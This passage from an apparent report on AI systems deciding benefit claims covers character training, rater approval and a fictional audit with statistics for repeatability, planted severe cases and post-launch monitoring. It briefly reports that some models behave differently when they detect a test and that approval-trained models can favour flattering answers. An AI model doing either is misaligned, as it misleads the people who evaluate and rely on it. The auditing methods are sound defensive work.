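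Since 2025, OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has included a fairness instruction to treat similar cases similarly and to ignore traits such as race or age when they are irrelevant to the decision. This supports separability and neutrality fairly directly, but someone still has to decide which cases are similar. A system that sees only diagnosis codes will classify many more cases as similar than one that reads the letters.

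An operator can read the developer's published principles to learn what the developer is aiming for, but has to compare the model's verdicts to find out how far training achieved it.

### Training on texts about compassion

Character training tries to make a principle part of how a model usually behaves by training it on documents or examples that express the principle. Some evidence about which texts have an effect comes from research on animal welfare. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) trained two small models on sets of 100 passages, each about 140 characters long. Paired sets differed in one feature, such as whether the writer used moral words. They then tested the models on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers, and measured how much more probability each model assigned to the answer that favoured animals than to the other.

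Moral vocabulary increased that preference by 0.174 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.073 in Mistral 7B, which had scored 0.774 and 0.594 on the same scale before training. Concrete sensory description reduced the preference by 0.064 and 0.072 compared with abstract description. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that writers who want to influence a model should state a position instead of describing a scene.

The evidence for that rule is mixed. One of the largest effects in Llama came from passages that contained no moral judgment but stated facts with certainty, such as that sensors had confirmed an animal was present. That effect was nearly absent in Mistral. The passages with severe harm also described different facts from those with mild harm, so comparing them tested more than style. Most of the training sets, including several meant to strengthen Llama's preference for animals, left that preference weaker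 than it was before any training.

A benefits agency should be particularly careful about applying the advice, because Brazilek and Dunn measured which of two written answers a model assigned a higher probability and didn't have the models decide any cases. A model trained on passages saying that every claimant deserves compassion might agree with that statement more strongly and still miss the doctor's page. The agency would do better to teach it to notice the page with worked files in which one concrete detail changes the outcome, along with files in which a similar detail doesn't.

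The order of training matters as well. Brazilek and Dunn describe earlier work in which later training for helpfulness weakened a compassionate attitude that developers had instilled. A developer should therefore test for the effect in the finished model.

### Warmth or impartial rules

Many developers train models on people's approval of individual answers. A rater who reads a moving letter may well prefer a generous, sympathetic reply to a correct refusal, and never see how the model treated a claimant with the same illness and a duller letter. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one, and that reward models trained on their preferences sometimes scored such answers higher too. Training on approval could also reward models for being swayed by vivid stories, although the comparison of Llama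 3 70B before and after instruction training is only weak evidence that it does.

The model may learn to be suspicious if agency managers rate its verdicts, or to approve claims if claimants do. A fairer method would show a rater two files that present the same facts in different writing styles and ask whether the model treated them alike. The rater would also see pairs of cases that differ in severity and so should not be treated alike.

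Training for strict impartiality could overcorrect, just as an instruction to disregard emotional language can. A better target is a model that reads an emotional letter closely and bases its verdict on the facts in it. The reply can still be warm. For example, one model could decide the case under the legal test, and another, instructed to be kind and unable to change the verdict, could write to the claimant. No study in this area has compared a model trained for warmth with one trained for impartial rules on the same claims.

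### Choosing what to train on

No published study has tested any of these methods on large numbers of decisions about people. The table lists faults that can occur with a single file, along with the training that might reduce each one.

| Fault | What to train on | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict changes with the style of a letter | The same facts in several styles, with one verdict | Misleading hints in exam questions (Irpan and colleagues; Imran and colleagues) |
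| The verdict changes with the order of documents | The same file in several orders | Document search (Frohmann and colleagues) |
| The verdict changes with the number of people waiting | The same file with different volume labels | None |
| Severe but rare cases get too little care | Queues that give those cases more weight | Text and image classification (Sagawa and colleagues) |

An agency should first check that its model has the fault, since training costs money and can introduce new problems. It should also keep some variations out of the training set for testing. Imran and colleagues trained on one kind of hint and tested on five others, and so discovered that the standard method had made GPT-OSS-20B more susceptible to one of the five. If an agency trains its model to ignore "case 412,006 of 1,000,000" and then tests it with the same words, a perfect result may mean only that the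 model has learned to ignore that phrase. A progress counter in a tool's output, which the model never saw in training, would be a more convincing test.

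## Auditing a system before and after launch, with a worked example

Suppose a state benefits office handles a million renewal claims a year and refuses about a fifth of them. For 5,000 of the claimants, a wrong refusal would have severe consequences, such as losing dialysis. To save money, the office wants a model to decide claims in batches of 25, working from short summaries of the files. The office and its results are fictional, but a real agency could use the same tests and calculations.

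Managers first write down which results would stop the launch, since they may be tempted to accept whatever score comes back. The production set-up may change at most 2% of verdicts beyond random variation. The audit must also show, with 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than 1% of severe cases, and that it makes no more errors than officials do on the same files.

### Step one: judge the same claims alone and as in production

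The office draws 2,000 claims at random from last year's files. The model decides each claim alone, from the full file, and then decides it again with the same prompt. In a third run, the software summarises and batches the claims as it would in production. The first two runs disagree on 40 claims, or 2%. The first and third disagree on 240, or 12%. The extra 10 percentage points mean that the outcome of about 100,000 claims a year would depend on how the office set up the system.

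The office needed the second single run to tell how much of the 12% was random variation. If the single runs had disagreed on 11% of claims, the production set-up would account for only about one percentage point, and the office would have to look for the main problem elsewhere.

If every verdict were independent, the 95% margin on the excess would be

1.96 × √[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 2,000] ≈ 0.016

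or 1.6 points, so the true figure would probably lie between 84,000 and 116,000 claims. Using the same claims in both comparisons tends to narrow this margin, because a close claim is likely to change in both. If all 40 claims that changed between the single runs also changed in production, the margin would be 1.3 points.

Shared prompts tend to widen the margin on the excess. Hida and colleagues point out that decisions made in one prompt may be correlated, so the usual formulas can understate the uncertainty. If m claims share a prompt and the correlation between their changes is ρ, the variance of the production figure grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 claims per prompt and a correlation of only 0.05, the margin rises from 1.6 points to 2.2. The office can deal with both problems by drawing whole prompts at random from its results, recalculating the excess, repeating this thousands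 of times, and taking the middle 95% of the recalculated values as the range. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, describe more elaborate methods that also estimate how difficult each item is.

The direction of the changes matters too. Of the 240 claims, 150 went from renewal to refusal and 90 went the other way. The net change is 60 claims, or 3%, which would mean 30,000 more refusals a year.

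Production uses summaries and batches the claims, while the single runs do neither, so the office tests each difference separately. Summaries without batching produce an excess of 3 points, and batching with full files produces 8. The two figures needn't add up to 10, because some claims change under either arrangement.

Two identical runs are useful only if the model generates a new answer each time. Some software saves each answer and returns it when the same prompt comes in again, so the second run just copies the first. Storing only the instructions to save money is harmless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) turned off answer storage when they tested 21 models that pick the better of two answers. One model, Qwen 3 8B, was almost perfectly repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Yet it favoured one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared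 in both orders and each position should have won half. They therefore recommend checking for position bias whenever a model looks highly repeatable.

### Step two: change one fact that matters and one that doesn't

A system that refuses everyone would pass step one perfectly. To catch such a system, the office takes 300 files and writes two new versions of each. One version has a decisive edit, which changes one fact so that the right verdict changes. The other has a control edit, which changes something that should make no difference. For the woman with periodic paralysis, the decisive edit reduces her attacks from two or three mornings a week to one a year, and the control edit rewrites the doctor's page in flat prose but keeps the facts.

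*HOLogicBench* (2026) used the same design on 250 law and finance cases. Its rules were precise enough for a proof checker to confirm that every decisive edit changed the right answer and every control edit preserved it. Benefits rules are usually too vague for that, so two eligibility specialists decide each version separately, and the office drops any file they disagree on. The office then gives the model each version in a separate prompt, as in *LLMs on Trial* (2025), so that it can't compare them. The office still uses the production summaries, to check whether they preserve the facts.

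*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) measures how often a model's answer stays the same after an irrelevant change and how often it changes after a material one. The office makes the second measure stricter by requiring the right verdict on both versions. Otherwise a model could get credit for responding to the change even if it wrongly refused the woman and wrongly renewed the version with one attack a year.

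| What changed | Files | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive fact in a coded field | 150 | Right on both versions: 144 |
| Decisive fact in a letter | 150 | Right on both versions: 102 |
| Style of a letter | 100 | Verdict changed: 14 |
| Order of the documents | 100 | Verdict changed: 3 |
| Number of claims said to be waiting | 100 | Verdict changed: 2 |

A system that refused everyone would score zero on every row. One that decided by coin toss would be right on both versions about a quarter of the time and would change its verdict on half the control edits.

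The office's system responds well to coded facts but much less well to facts in letters. In 33 of the 48 letter files it got wrong, the summary had left out the decisive fact. In the other 15, the model received the fact but misjudged it. The changes for document order and volume are close to the 2% that random variation produced in step one, but the 14 changes for style are not. If the office had reported only the average for all the control edits, about 6%, it might have missed the problem with style. It should also run the unedited files twice, because verdicts may vary more than usual in files where one fact decides the outcome. Because the test files are unusual in this way, the office can't scale these results up to a million ordinary claims.

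### Step three: plant severe cases

A random sample of 2,000 claims contains only about ten severe ones, too few to test, so the office adds 300 from old files in which specialists agree that the claimant qualifies. It changes the names and dates and mixes the files in unmarked. The files need to look ordinary because some models may behave differently when they detect a test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found models that can do this. The office also adds some similar-looking cases that don't qualify, because otherwise a system that renewed every claim would pass.

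The system misses none of the 300. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a system that missed one severe case in a hundred would still pass this test about once in 20 attempts. More generally, when a test of n cases finds no misses, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about

3 / n

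This is the rule of three, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. With 300 cases the limit is 1%, or 50 of the 5,000 people each year. The real number may well be lower, but the test can't show that. If the system had missed one planted case, the limit would have been about 1.6%, or nearly 80 people.

The office would need 2,995 planted cases without a miss to bring the limit down to 0.1%, or five people a year. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures but is weak evidence about rare ones. By Kaur's method, 300 clean cases are about 4.5 times as likely if the miss rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. But they are only about 1.2 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so they hardly help distinguish those two rates.

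The rule assumes that the planted cases are independent and resemble real ones. Copying ten files 30 times with new names would add little information. The office notices that nearly all its planted cases have a clear diagnosis code, although step two found that the system handled letters poorly, so it plants another 100 in which only a letter shows how severe the case is. The system misses nine of them. The woman's file would belong in this group.

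An office that wants separate limits for several kinds of severe case needs even more files. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) explains that each limit needs a stricter confidence level if all the limits must hold together. For five kinds of case, the office could use 99% for each, and would then need 4,603 clean cases of each kind to show a miss rate below 0.1%.

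That may not be the best use of specialists' time. If each planted case takes half an hour to prepare, 3,000 would take 1,500 hours. At the same pace, people could read all of a year's 5,000 real severe claims in 2,500 hours. The office could send every severe claim to a person and use planted cases mainly to test whether the software correctly identifies severe claims.

### Step four: give officials the same files

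Some errors are unavoidable, so the office needs to know how many its own staff would make. Two officials separately decide 500 of the 2,000 claims without seeing the model's verdicts. A panel of specialists, who may phone claimants and doctors, then decides the correct answer to each claim. The officials are wrong on 14% of claims on average and disagree with each other on 18%. The model is wrong on 10% when it reads each full file alone.

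On the 100 claims that depend most on a letter, the officials are wrong on 20% and the model on 29%. With so few files, the gap could be due to chance, so the office has both decide another 400 before it chooses whether officials or the model should handle these claims.

Human offices can be far from perfect. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans with low incomes buy food, 17% of decisions to deny, suspend or end a household's benefits in fiscal year 2023 were inaccurate, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The share of these cases with at least one error rises to 44.5% when it includes faulty procedures, late action and unclear or missing notices. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), also from the Food and Nutrition Service, gives a similar national rate of 43.8% for 2024, with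 states ranging from 7.1% in South Dakota to 82.3% in Georgia. Another agency can't simply use these figures as its benchmark, because its rules and files are different.

Two careful people can also disagree often. When Figalová and colleagues had people and models select studies for a review, the lead reviewer and the team of assistants agreed on 72.8% of records. GPT-5.4 agreed with the reviewer on 71.2% and with the team on 74.0%, so it differed from people about as often as they differed from each other. But people and models made different errors. Each of seven eligible records was included in only one of the nine sets of decisions, and always by a person.

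High agreement can also be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If the panel renews 80% of claims, a system that renews everyone will agree with it 80% of the time. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The system that renews everyone gets a kappa of 0. A system that renews 80% of claims and agrees with the panel on 90% gets 0.69, since chance would produce 68% agreement. Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so the office should also report wrongful refusals and wrongful renewals separately.

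If specialists can't check enough files, the office might use a second model to judge whether verdicts are right. It should not take that model's score at face value. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct verdicts but catches only half of the wrong ones. If 80% of the verdicts are correct, it will approve 86% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction:

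true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share the judge approves, q₁ the share of correct verdicts it accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong verdicts it catches. In this example, 0.36 divided by 0.45 gives 80% again. The office still needs specialists to label a sample, because it can't estimate q₀ and q₁ without one. If the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, the judge can barely tell right from wrong, and small errors in those estimates will produce large errors in the result.

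### Repairing the faults before launch

The office can't launch yet, because it has exceeded its limit for changed verdicts and missed too many severe cases documented in letters. It matches each fault with a repair:

| What the results look like | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical single runs often disagree | A vague criterion or many close claims | Define the criterion and send claims with split verdicts to a person |
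| Verdicts change when full files share a prompt | Other people's claims | Put one claim in each prompt |
| The model responds to coded facts but not to letters | Pages missing from the summary, or poor reading | Pass on the full file, then retest the letters that the model misread |
| Verdicts change with the style of a letter | The model responds to wording | Have it quote the relevant fact and name the criterion before deciding |
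| The model answers "refuse" to both versions of most files | A prompt or answer format that favours refusal | Explain both outcomes equally and allow "cannot tell" |
| The system misses severe cases | Software doesn't recognise them, or the model misjudges them | Add flags that don't depend on the verdict and send flagged claims to a person |

The office then repeats the audit with new files, since staff may have adjusted the prompt to suit the old ones. In a sample of 2,000 claims, the single runs disagree with each other on 42, and the new production set-up differs from the first single run on 46. The excess is 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.9, so the set-up could still be changing the outcome of up to 11,000 claims a year, but this is within the 2% limit. The system also catches all 300 new planted cases, half of which depend on a letter.

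### Step five: keep checking after launch

A good result applies only to the system the office tested, so the office should repeat the first three steps after any change to the model, the prompt, the batch size or the software that prepares the files. If the change could affect accuracy, officials should also decide a new set of files.

The company that hosts a model may update it without telling customers, so the office also needs a routine check. Rao and colleagues' report for NIST, the American standards agency, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and still listed how often to monitor as an open question. One cheap option is to rerun the same 500 files every week and compare the verdicts with those from launch. If 2% of verdicts normally change between runs, about ten will differ. Twenty or more would differ by chance only about three times in a thousand, so a count that high should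 trigger a full audit.

If the office uses a second model as a judge, it has to remeasure the judge's accuracy whenever it replaces the main model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. One judge was fairly good at distinguishing one model's right answers from its wrong ones, but barely better than chance with the other model's. In one comparison that used the same correction for the judge's errors on both models, the result showed with high confidence that the better model was worse.

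SNAP's case reviews are a practical model for checking real decisions. Under eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose*, states review households that receive benefits separately from those whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended. eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires large states to review at least 2,400 cases a year from the first group and 800 from the second. They may review 1,020 and 680 instead if they agree not to challenge their error rates because of the sample size. States draw cases at random every month and can't replace a household that is difficult to review. Federal staff then check some of the state's reviews, normally at least 400 for a large state that uses the smaller sample, according to eCFR.

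Separate samples keep errors in refusals from being hidden by the much larger number of renewals. They also help when an agency is penalized only for errors in the cases it approves. SNAP's payment error rate, which covers only households that received benefits, was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. USDA (2026) says that states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5 to 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027. A state could lower its rate by refusing doubtful applicants, and any wrongful refusals would show up only in the sample of refusals.

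The office should depart from SNAP's rules in one respect, by including households whose cases closed because their certification period expired. In a renewal system, leaving them out could exclude people who lost their benefits because they never received a form or couldn't complete it.

Most people whose claims it refuses never appeal. Suppose it refuses 200,000 claims in the first year, 10,000 people appeal, and 4,000 win. The office draws a random sample of 800 cases from the 190,000 refusals that were not appealed. Reviewers look at the original documents, contact claimants where necessary, and find that 64 refusals, or 8%, were wrong. That suggests about 15,200 wrongful refusals among people who did not appeal, with a 95% range of roughly 11,600 to 18,800, compared with the 4,000 uncovered by appeals.

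Reviewers also record the cause of each error. If 24 of the 64 people had sent a handwritten page that never reached the model, fixing the scanner would protect future claimants but leave the earlier refusals in place. The sample contains only about one in 240 of the people who didn't appeal, so the office should search its logs for every refusal with a missing page and reopen those claims. This search would find the woman with periodic paralysis, who probably wouldn't be in the sample.
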